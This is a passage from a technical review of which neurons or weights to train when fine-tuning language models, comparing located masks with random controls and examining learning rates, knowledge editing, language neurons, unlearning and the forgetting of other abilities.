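| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

A mask chosen without any training, gradients or task data came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps. But it covered three-quarters of the weights, and a random mask of the same size was only 1.5 points behind it. Almost all of that gap comes from the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem exam, where the scores were 40.3% with the chosen mask and 34.7% with the random one. On the other three test sets, the two masks were within half a point of each other.

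Principal weights did worse than non-principal ones at both points, and here the two masks were the same size. Zhu and colleagues also tried PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from a matrix's largest patterns. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. These results suggest that principal weights are a poor choice for reinforcement learning, but Zhu and colleagues appear to have used the same learning rate for every mask, which may not suit them all equally well.

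### Predicting the scores after fine-tuning

A developer can get more information by training the model briefly before choosing the mask. NeFT's selection was already usable after 800 steps at the ordinary learning rate. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues use a much smaller trial run of one pass through 1% of the training data, at 1% of the learning rate. They then predict how important each neuron would be if training continued in the same direction.

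They start from the attribution patching score. Write θ for all the model's weights, X(θ) for the difference between the neuron's clean and corrupted activations, and Y(θ) for the gradient. The score is then

E(θ) = X(θ) × Y(θ)

Fine-tuning changes θ, which changes both X and Y. The prediction takes five steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from those after the trial run. The difference, d, gives the direction in which training starts to move the model.
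2. Approximate the effect of a small move on the score. With S(θ) for the gradient of E with respect to the weights, E(θ + d) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · d. By the product rule, S(θ) · d = (change in X) × Y + X × (change in Y).
3. Assume that full fine-tuning continues in a straight line, so the final weights are θ + K × d. The number K, which the paper calls the step scalar, says how many times further than the trial run the model travels.
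4. Add up the changes in the score along this line. The total is the integral of S(θ + t × d) · d as t goes from 0 to K.
5. Approximate the integral by averaging the rates of change at the two ends and multiplying by K.

The result is

predicted score = E(θ) + K × ½ × [S(θ) · d + S(θ + K × d) · d]

Calculating exactly how Y changes would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues avoid them by subtracting the gradient in the original model from the gradient in the trial model.

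Take a neuron whose activation difference rises by 0.02 with each trial-run length and whose gradient rises by 0.03:

| | Original model | After the trial run | At K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, X | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Gradient, Y | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Score, X × Y | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.160 |

The rate of change at the start is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.008. At K = 10 it is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.020. The average is 0.014, so the predicted score is 0.020 + 10 × 0.014 = 0.160, which is exactly right in this case.

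A second neuron has a score of 0.100 throughout. It ranks above the first neuron in both the original model and the trial model, but below it in the prediction. If the mask has room for only one of them, the prediction changes which neuron the developer trains.

### Choosing K

There is no single correct K, because fine-tuning can end at many different sets of weights. Chen and colleagues therefore draw ten values of K at random from a range and average the predicted scores. The best range was about 10–80 for tasks where the model initially scored near zero, such as logic and arithmetic, and 0–10 for tasks it could already do fairly well.

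Chen and colleagues found these ranges by fully fine-tuning the model and checking which values of K best predicted its 50 most important components. The method's settings therefore relied on information from after training, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. For a new task, a developer could use the model's initial accuracy to choose a range. They also trained a small network to predict K, but its training also used the fully fine-tuned model.

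The exact value of K may not matter much. In the version that assigns LoRA ranks to components, arithmetic accuracy was 99.2% when the small network predicted a K of 25 and 100% when it predicted 77.

### Where the prediction could fail

Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's weights in the same direction throughout. The first hundred examples may mainly teach the model the answer format, with later examples changing the weights in a different direction as it learns the skill itself. This could be true of the logic questions. Their only answers are "True" and "False", so a model that followed the format and guessed would get about half of them right. An initial accuracy near zero suggests that the model wasn't answering in the required format.

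The prediction also covers less of the full run than its name suggests. The full run makes three passes through all the data, so it takes about 300 times as many steps as the trial run, each up to 100 times as large. If both runs use AdamW with the same batch size and constant learning rates, the full run's steps add up to about 30,000 times the total length of the trial run's. Many of those steps will cancel out, but a K of 80 corresponds to only about the first 0.3% of the total. The method may therefore predict which weights matter early in fine-tuning rather than at the end.

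This could explain why a trial run on 1% of the data predicted the final components better than one on 10% or 20%, and why lower learning rates helped too. Chen and colleagues say that a small d leaves more room to vary K. But a longer run should give a better idea of where training is heading, so perhaps the straight-line assumption works only near the start. Runs on only one or two examples gave unreliable predictions.

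Rounding is another risk. The trial run's learning rate is only 10⁻⁷, so most entries of d would round to zero unless the developer calculated d from a 32-bit copy of the weights.

The last two steps of the derivation may also be unnecessary. To calculate S(θ + K × d), the developer has to move the weights to that point and run the model there. Attribution patching on the same model would give E(θ + K × d) without approximating the integral. Chen and colleagues compare their prediction with attribution patching on the trial model, but not with this simpler alternative.

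Even at its best, the prediction is rough. On four small language tasks, the method identified 28–36% of the fully fine-tuned model's 50 most important components, compared with 18–24% for the original model's scores and 18–22% for the trial model's. Its rankings were consistent, however, with correlations of at least 0.83 for the top 50 components when Chen and colleagues varied the random seeds, the trial data and the values of K.

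### Results on Mistral-7B

In the neuron-level experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the top 20% of neurons in Mistral-7B, counting each weight as a neuron. They don't explain how they assign an activation to a single weight. The table compares ways of choosing the mask, with full fine-tuning as a baseline.

| Weights trained | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 94.0% | 15.7% |
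| Random 20% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 43.8% |
| Top 20% in the original model | 87.5% | 95.5% | 55.8% |
| Top 20% after the trial run | 92.8% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Top 20% by prediction | 98.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

On arithmetic, the predicted mask scored 43 points higher than the mask from the original model. The trial run accounts for 31 of those points and the extrapolation for the other 12. A developer could get most of the benefit by running attribution patching after a very short trial run, without choosing K. The extrapolation mattered more on harder problems, with up to seven digits or six operations, where the other masks' accuracy fell steeply.

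On logic, a sub-network chosen from the original model did slightly worse than one chosen at random. This fits the argument that a model's current mechanisms are a poor guide to a task it can't yet do. On language understanding, all the masks scored within 1.3 points of each other, so the choice made little difference.

The paper reports different language-understanding scores in two tables. The predicted mask scores 96.3% in the table that compares masks but 86.3% in the table that compares the method with competitors. The component-level version also differs by ten points, at 97.6% and 87.6%, though its logic and arithmetic scores are the same in both tables. This is probably a typing error, but the paper also reports 97.6% for sentiment classification alone, so one table may cover fewer tasks than the other.

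At the component level, the trial run alone scored 99.6% on arithmetic, the prediction scored 100%, and randomly allocating the same LoRA ranks scored 76.4%. The method also did best on arithmetic in the larger models Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, but the time needed to find the components grew quickly with model size.

All these tasks have one-token answers. Chen and colleagues chose them because they make causal effects easier to measure, but they acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following needs much longer answers.

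### Why did full fine-tuning do so badly?

Full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples per type of problem scored only 15.7% on arithmetic, where guessing among the seven options would score about 14%. Many of the wrong options aren't numbers. One question asks for 80 plus 29 and includes "#####" and "dnfidlg" among the options. A model that had learned only to pick a number would do better than 15.7% on a question like that, so this training run probably failed.

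Full fine-tuning most likely scored lower because the learning rate was too high for training every weight, as may also have happened in the NeFT experiments. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method and don't report tuning it for full fine-tuning. The random mask's result supports this explanation. The mask used no information about the task but scored 28 points higher than full fine-tuning, so restricting training helped regardless of which weights were in the mask.

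The paper also gives inconsistent results for full fine-tuning. In the component-level half of the table, the full fine-tuning row lists 71.8% on arithmetic and 99.7% on logic. That row may describe LoRA with the same rank everywhere, but the paper defines it as ordinary training of all the weights. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues use a fully fine-tuned model in place of the ideal one because, they say, its accuracy is satisfactory. They also use it to set K for arithmetic, where a score of 15.7% would be too low for the model to represent the ideal.

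The comparison with full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence on whether localisation is worthwhile. Comparing the masks with each other is more informative because each trains the same number of weights, but runs at several learning rates are needed to show whether the predicted mask keeps such a large lead.

### Choosing again during training

A developer who can't predict which weights to train could change the mask as new evidence arrives. Zhu and colleagues suggest refreshing their masks during training but haven't tested it. In *HypoLoop*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on scientific models, which predict things such as fluid flow, molecular properties or the distance to objects in a photograph.

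In each round, the model makes predictions and then receives the correct measurements. A language model, either DeepSeek or Claude, reads a summary of the errors and a record of earlier edits, then proposes which blocks of weights to change and how much each error should count. An optimiser calculates the changes, and the system keeps them only if they improve predictions on data held back from the fit. One version of the method can choose blocks from the whole model in every round, while another stays within the blocks chosen at the start.

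Li and colleagues compared changing the location of the editable weights with keeping it fixed, using about 8,000 editable weights in both cases. On Burgers' equation, a standard test problem in fluid dynamics, changing the location reduced the error by 59% with DeepSeek and 48% with Claude. On a mathematical optimisation task, the reductions were only 6% and 5%.

These results don't clearly show that repeated selection is necessary. For Burgers' equation, the fixed version edited mostly late layers, while the flexible version moved to the first convolutional layer and stayed there. Choosing that layer at the start might have worked as well. Across all 22 tasks, with DeepSeek making the proposals, the version that could search the whole model did better than the fixed version on eight, worse on seven and the same on seven.

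Li and colleagues start each fit from the original weights, so weights that drop out of the selection return to their old values. In ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, those weights would keep their changes. Each new selection would then add to the number of altered weights, and after enough rounds the result could be close to full fine-tuning.

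## Do located neurons train better than randomly chosen ones?

If training a few located neurons beats full fine-tuning, the method may have found the right neurons, or changing fewer weights may help regardless of which ones they are, for example by limiting overfitting. A control that trains the same number of randomly chosen weights can separate these explanations. Comparing the control with full fine-tuning measures the effect of training fewer weights, and comparing it with the located neurons measures the effect of choosing which weights to train.

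The evidence so far is mixed. Training randomly chosen neurons gave much worse results on school mathematics than training the neurons NeFT selected, but *Navigating by Old Maps* found no substantial advantage in training located components over random ones.

### What a fair control needs

The randomly chosen weights should match the located ones in number, layer and matrix type. Suppose the located neurons are mostly in the last ten layers of a model, while the randomly chosen ones are spread over all 32. If training the located neurons works better, the last ten layers may just be a better place to train, and any other neurons there might have done as well.

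The random weights should also be arranged like the located neurons, which are whole rows or columns of a matrix. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, found that training whole columns gave lower scores than training randomly scattered weights, and that its scores fell faster as fewer weights were trained. Scattered weights are therefore too strong a control for located neurons.

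Neuron activity may matter too. The gradient of a hidden unit's output vector is proportional to the unit's activation, so the vector gets almost no gradient if the unit is nearly inactive on the training data. Many localisation methods favour active neurons, so the control neurons should be about as active as the located ones.

Finally, the developer needs to tune the learning rate for each mask individually, using separate validation data and the same number of attempts per mask. The developer should also repeat the experiment with several random masks and training seeds, since one random mask may be unusually good or bad.

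### Editing facts in the "wrong" layer

An early reason for caution about localisation came from research on knowledge editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, already completed correctly. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to estimate which layers held each fact. They added noise to the subject of the prompt, such as "Paris", then restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

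Next, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the down projection of a single layer. They tried this at nine layers. Tracing scores were a poor guide to where edits would work. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

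ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they trained the model to answer the noised prompt correctly, which is close to what tracing measures.

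They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The experiment concerns single facts and whole layers, so localisation may still help in choosing neurons for a skill.

### Random masks and the learning rate

Xu and Zhang tested how few weights a model needs for fine-tuning if the developer chooses them at random. They used three sizes of OPT, an open model family, and 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Their masks covered only the query and value matrices, and they searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives average scores:

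| Weights trained | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, training a random 0.001% of the weights, about 130,000 of them, came within a point of full fine-tuning. In the smaller models, training the same fraction lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. Training so few weights also did worse with more data. On a set of reading questions with 27,300 training examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 with a random 0.1% of the weights trained, and 72.2 with 0.001%. These experiments didn't test located weights, so they show that random weights are a strong baseline, but they don't show that location is irrelevant.

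The sparser the mask, the higher the learning rate it needed. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at classifying the sentiment of film reviews:

| | All weights | Random 1% | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Best learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The best learning rate for the sparsest mask was 50,000 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A simple example shows why. Suppose training should raise a model's output by 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from that target. Moving a trainable weight by one unit changes the output by a fixed amount, which the table calls the weight's effect. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, and here that curvature is the sum of the squared effects.

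| Trainable weights | Effect of each | Highest stable rate | Distance each must move | Progress after one step at a rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1% |

The first and last rows show that freezing 99 of 100 equal weights makes a higher learning rate both safe, because the curvature falls, and necessary, because the remaining weight has to move 100 times as far. Xu and Zhang measured both effects in the OPT models. They also found that sparse masks caught up at low learning rates when trained for longer, so the poor scores at those rates came from unfinished training.

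The last two rows apply the same reasoning to masks of equal size. A localisation method is meant to select weights with a large effect, like the one in the second row, while a random choice is more likely to select one like the weight in the third. At a shared learning rate of 0.01, training the located weight reaches the target in one step, while training the random weight makes little progress. But at a rate of 1, the random weight would also reach the target in one step. AdamW narrows the difference because it moves both weights about equally far per step, but the random weight would still need about ten times as many steps.

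A comparison at one learning rate can therefore show that located neurons learn faster, but it can't rule out that random neurons could learn equally well. The comparison can also mislead if the shared rate is so high that it damages one set of weights and not the other.

### The best edit at a random location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have located a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-7B, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

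They started by repeating an earlier experiment called inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, they took the difference between its average activations on true and false answers, and added a multiple of this difference to the head's output as the model generated text. They scored the answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model couldn't score well by avoiding every question.

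The localisation initially looked convincing because the edit worked much better at the 16 selected heads than at 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). At the random heads, it often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But the choice of heads and the edit came from the same activations. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at some head, the difference between that head's average activations for the two may be mostly noise, and adding it will achieve little. The random heads may have done badly because their edits were poor, even if better edits would have worked.

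Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each location. They paired true and false answers to the same question and trained with IPO, a method for learning from preferences. For each pair, it computes

gap = log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false))

where p is the probability the edited model gives to an answer and p₀ is the original model's. The gap starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour the true answer. Training moves it towards a fixed target, which was between 1 and 5 in these experiments.

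The edit itself is a rank-1 LoRA on the output matrix W of an attention layer, written so that it acts on the heads:

new output = W × o + (a · o) × W × b

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, b is the vector added to them, and a · o sets the strength of the edit for each token. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by keeping b at zero for all the others. They used higher learning rates when they edited fewer heads: 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 and 0.002 for one.

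The trained edit gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness when it could use every head. It did about as well with only the 16 selected heads, but this is not strong evidence for the location, because the 16 random heads were often just as good. The simpler edit had failed at those same random heads.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so they also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the edit to all heads, and none of those five heads had high probing accuracy. The change therefore didn't depend on any particular head.

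The other 19 heads did less well, so location still mattered when the edit was that small. The published procedure restricts b but not a, so the strength of an edit at one head can depend on all 32 heads in its layer. For a single head, a contains 4,096 of the 4,224 trainable numbers. An edit at a random head could therefore be using information about truthfulness from another head in that layer, and restricting a as well would be a stricter test. In the comparison, "aligning the full model" meant training only a rank-1 change to the attention output matrices.

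The experiment shows that a successful edit doesn't prove where a behaviour is located, since edits elsewhere can succeed equally well. The selected heads may still have a special role, because editing them worked slightly better than editing random heads when the model ranked fixed true and false answers instead of writing its own.

It also doesn't show whether the choice of which neurons are trained affects side effects. The main score covers only answers to one kind of question, so two edits could score equally well on truthfulness even if one of them also damaged the model's arithmetic.

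### Two experiments with language neurons

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether training language neurons helps a model apply what it learns in English to other languages. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. Their main selection method, from Tang and colleagues, measures how often each hidden unit is active in each language and picks those active mostly in a few languages.

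They trained the models on 100,000 English examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B:

| MLP neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| English neurons | 80.2% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Neurons of the tested language | 80.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
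| Random neurons | 80.1% | 74.8% | 69.8% |

Training the language neurons didn't help, and neither did training random ones. But the setup made it unlikely that training either set would have much effect. The neuron-training runs also trained the attention layers and the classification head, and Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the attention layers were already effective for learning the task. They used a learning rate of 0.000001, while the best LoRA rates that Xu and Zhang found for Llama-2-7B were at least 100 times as high. The training text was in English, and most Hindi neurons should rarely be active on English text, so they probably received very small gradients.

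The random control wasn't closely matched either. It used ten neurons in every layer, while the located sets for one group of languages had from none to 283. The study shows that this way of training language neurons doesn't improve transfer from English, but it is weak evidence on whether the choice of neurons matters when most of the learning happens in the neurons.

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, used the same selection method with better results. They trained only the language neurons, which hold 0.2–1% of the model's weights, and froze everything else. They trained on up to 100 million tokens of text in the target language, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The table gives averages over 12 languages in Llama-3.1-8B:

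| Test | Original model | Random neurons | Language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 28.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Translation from English | 11.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General abilities | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

For translation, training random neurons worked almost as well as training language neurons. On a second set of translations into English, it worked slightly better, scoring 24.5 compared with 24.3. The differences were large on the other tests, where training random neurons left the model worse than before. In this experiment, the choice of neurons seems to have had more effect on how much training damaged the model's other abilities than on how much the model learned about translation.

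The control doesn't show that language specificity caused the difference. The random neurons were spread evenly over the layers, while the language neurons were mostly in the upper ones. Both sets used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for random neurons in early layers, where a change affects all later layers. The language neurons were also selected for being unusually active in the target language. A better comparison would use random neurons from the same layers, with similar activity and their own learning rate.

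### Early, middle and late layers

The clearest evidence that it matters which part of a model is trained comes from experiments on large regions. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA adapters either in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or in only eight early, eight middle or eight late layers. They taught the model five kinds of invented material, including new words ("daxel" means bird), new facts, and rules about when to ask a user for missing information.

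They measured whether the model learned the material (acquisition), could use it in new contexts (transfer), and refrained from applying it where it didn't belong (boundedness). They planned comparisons based on where they expected each kind of learning to work best, rather than testing every possible difference. The table shows one measure for each task, with the difference between the two regions in the planned comparison and its 95% confidence interval in percentage points.

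| Task and measure | Early | Middle | Late | All layers | Planned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words, acquisition | 97.2% | 86.4% | 76.3% | 99.7% | Early over late: 20.9 (17.2 to 23.6) |
| New facts, transfer | 20.4% | 35.3% | 63.1% | 82.0% | Late over early: 42.7 (35.3 to 47.3) |
| Rules of behaviour, boundedness | 73.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% | 89.6% | Middle over late: 21.6 (15.3 to 26.7) |
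| Cause and effect, transfer | 55.1% | 68.0% | 58.7% | 80.2% | Middle over early: 12.9 (2.0 to 22.0) |
| Procedures, transfer | 33.8% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 68.7% | Middle over early: 28.7 (23.3 to 34.0) |

The adapter in all layers had about four times the capacity of the regional adapters, so Ramnauth and Scassellati equalised capacity in two controls, either by raising the rank of the regional adapters from 8 to 32 or by lowering the rank of the full adapter from 8 to 2. The differences between regions largely remained. For new facts, transfer was 62–65% with late adapters and 16–19% with early ones. Spreading the same capacity over all layers gave 83–86%, so training only the best region was still worse than training all layers.

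They repeated the comparisons in four other models, keeping the same amounts of training data. Training the expected region worked better in all five models for facts, rules and procedures. For new words, it worked better in four, but in Qwen2.5-14B late layers beat early ones by 47.7 points. So the best place to train depends on the model as well as the task.

The confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they come from only three seeds. In the comparison across models, middle layers beat early layers on cause and effect by only 2.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, down from 12.9. The advantage of late layers for facts was more consistent, at 48.7 points compared with 42.7. The study also doesn't report tuning the learning rate for each region, so part of the difference could come from one rate suiting some regions better than others.

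These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal but that causal tracing didn't help in choosing one. Neither study shows that particular neurons within a layer are better to train than their neighbours. The adapter results do show that a random control can be badly misleading if it comes from the wrong layers. It could score 40 points lower than the located neurons even if the localisation method had found only the right part of the network.

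### Learning something new and removing it

Location may matter more for removing knowledge than for adding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew in advance where the details would be stored. They then tested whether existing unlearning methods changed the weights that held the details to be forgotten.

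The methods performed well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, it removed the information more thoroughly and resisted those attacks better.

The models had learned many of the details in randomly chosen weights, so those weights didn't need any special role beforehand. Once the details were stored, it helped to know exactly where they were. Hase and colleagues found that tracing was no guide even to erasing facts, possibly because they judged success by the model's output. An edit elsewhere can override a fact in the output without removing it from the weights. Facts learned in ordinary training may be less neatly separated than the planted details, and developers don't know their true location.

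The size of the mask and the difficulty of the task probably explain some of the disagreement between studies about learning. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, sets of 16 random heads often worked as well as selected ones, but most single heads didn't. Xu and Zhang's sparsest masks were nearly sufficient for a large model with 1,000 examples per task, but fell well behind in a smaller model with more data. Random weights did worst against located ones on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues' predicted mask beat a random mask of the same size by 55 points on that task, though the two were compared at only one learning rate.

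## What happens to a model's other abilities when only a few neurons are trained?

Training only a few neurons often preserves a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning does, but it doesn't guarantee this. In one safety experiment, a model lost all of its measured general abilities even though training changed only about 0.5% of its weights. Several published comparisons also overstate the benefit of training only a few neurons, because their baseline method failed to learn the target task.

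### Why frozen weights don't guarantee unchanged behaviour

Training a neuron changes how the model processes every input that activates that neuron, including inputs from other tasks. Suppose mathematics training raises one entry of a neuron's output vector from 0.50 to 0.60. On a mathematics prompt where the neuron's activation is 3, the matching entry of the residual stream is 0.3 higher than before training. On a French prompt where the activation is 2, it is 0.2 higher, even if the training data contained no French. All later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so their frozen neurons may activate differently.

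Whether this helps or harms the model's French depends on the gradients of the two tasks. For one small step of masked gradient descent,

change in the other task's loss ≈ −step size × sum over trained weights of (target gradient × other gradient)

Updating a weight to improve the target task also improves the other task if the two gradients have the same sign for that weight, and harms it if they have opposite signs. A mask removes the frozen weights from the sum, but the tasks may still conflict over the weights that are trained.

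Neurons selected for one task often matter for others. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* scored neurons by multiplying the size of their activation by the size of its gradient, then kept those whose score for one programming language was at least 1.5 times their score for any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the 4,656 Python neurons reduced the share of problems solved from 46% to 8% in Python and from 41% to 9% in JavaScript. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced the JavaScript share only to 37%. The 315 Go neurons were much more specific, since switching them off reduced the share from 35% to 4% in Go but only from 46% to 45% in Python. The amount of sharing also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript performance.

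Small weight changes can still be harmful. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studies models that become less safe after training on reasoning tasks, and notes that such narrow fine-tuning changes the weights very little overall.

There is also a theoretical argument for masks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which each task has its own group of neurons, aligned with that task's feature. It proves that SFT on one task can overwrite another task's neurons if the two features are similar enough. The other task's neurons then already respond to the new feature, and training turns them towards it at least as fast as it turns the new task's own neurons. Freezing the other task's neurons would prevent this, so a mask should help most when the tasks are similar, although that is also when their neurons are hardest to separate.

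A developer can also restrain a model's activations instead of its weights. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* trains all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B but adds a term to the loss that keeps the neurons' activations on general instructions close to the original model's. The neurons selected for the task changed about as much as they did without this term, while the other neurons changed less, with a difference of 32.8% on a biomedical dataset. This limits the indirect changes in activations that a mask can't prevent.

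### Comparing forgetting at equal gain

A method can forget less just because it learns less. Take a model with four weights, a target gradient of 2, 2, 1 and 1, and another task's gradient of −1, 0, −1 and 0. One step of size 0.01 has these approximate effects:

| Weights trained | Fall in target loss | Rise in the other task's loss | Rise per unit of target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.3 |
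| Two at random (average) | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| Second and fourth | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| First and third | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.6 |

The random mask halves both the learning and the forgetting. If the developer trained with it for twice as long to reach the same target loss, it would cause as much forgetting as training all four weights. Only the mask with the second and fourth weights improves the trade-off, and the mask with the first and third makes it worse.

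A fair test compares methods at the same gain on the target task. The developer can save checkpoints throughout each run and compare how well those with equal target scores retain other abilities. Each method needs its own learning rate, and the comparison needs a control that trains randomly chosen neurons. If full fine-tuning makes the model worse at the target task, there is no gain to match, and bad training settings may have caused the loss of other abilities.

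### Finding the keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues trained "keystone neurons", which every task uses, rather than task-specific ones. They found these neurons with only four prompts: a multiple-choice knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a request for a Python function and a word problem in Chinese. The model wrote a full answer to each prompt, and they averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the answer's tokens. Within each weight matrix, they kept only the neurons that were among the most active for all four prompts.

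They rank the remaining neurons by activation and switch them off, starting from the top, until the model's abilities collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this takes 90 neurons. Since they use the collapse to set the size of the group, the collapse is partly built into the definition. The small number is surprising, though, because when they switched off neurons at random, they had to remove about 144,000 before all four test scores reached zero.

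Several other controls support the claim that the keystone neurons are unusual. Switching off the same number of neurons with especially large weights lowered the general-knowledge score only from 0.713 to 0.676, but lowered the mathematics score from 0.496 to 0.295. Replacing each keystone neuron's activation with its average reduced every score to zero, so the model depends on the exact values at each token. Swapping each keystone neuron for a random one from the same matrix also reduced every score to zero.

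A score of zero doesn't always mean that the model has lost all its knowledge. Guessing on the general-knowledge test would give about 25%, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving answers in a form that can be scored. All four of Qwen3-8B's scores fell to zero, but its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It could still predict text fairly well, so its collapse may be largely a failure to complete answers. The damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went much further, with perplexity rising from 12 to 522.

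Different prompts lead to much the same set of neurons, but whether that set stays the same through training is less clear. Ji and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates most of the keystone neurons and that later training mainly adds more. They find high overlaps between base and instruction-tuned versions in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, but in Gemma 3 many keystone neurons were replaced by others. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model has only 30 keystone neurons, so at least 60 of the instruction-tuned model's 90 weren't in the base model's set.

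### Training only the keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions, either with all weights free or with only the rows and columns of the keystone neurons free. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test | 8B, original | 8B, all weights | 8B, keystone | 1B, original | 1B, all weights | 1B, keystone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 31.4 | 51.2 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
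| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.4 | 70.1 | 84.3 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | 77.2 | 60.8 | 76.6 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 53.2 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 24.6 | 33.1 | 33.9 |

In the larger model, training only the keystone neurons preserved other abilities far better than full fine-tuning did. But the comparison is mostly between a model that training damaged and one that it hardly changed. Full fine-tuning lowered the score on MATH500, the task it was supposed to teach, by 18 points. Training the keystone neurons raised the score by 1.6 points, which is eight more correct answers out of 500 and could easily be chance. Both methods used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00002, and Ji and colleagues don't report tuning the rate separately for each method.

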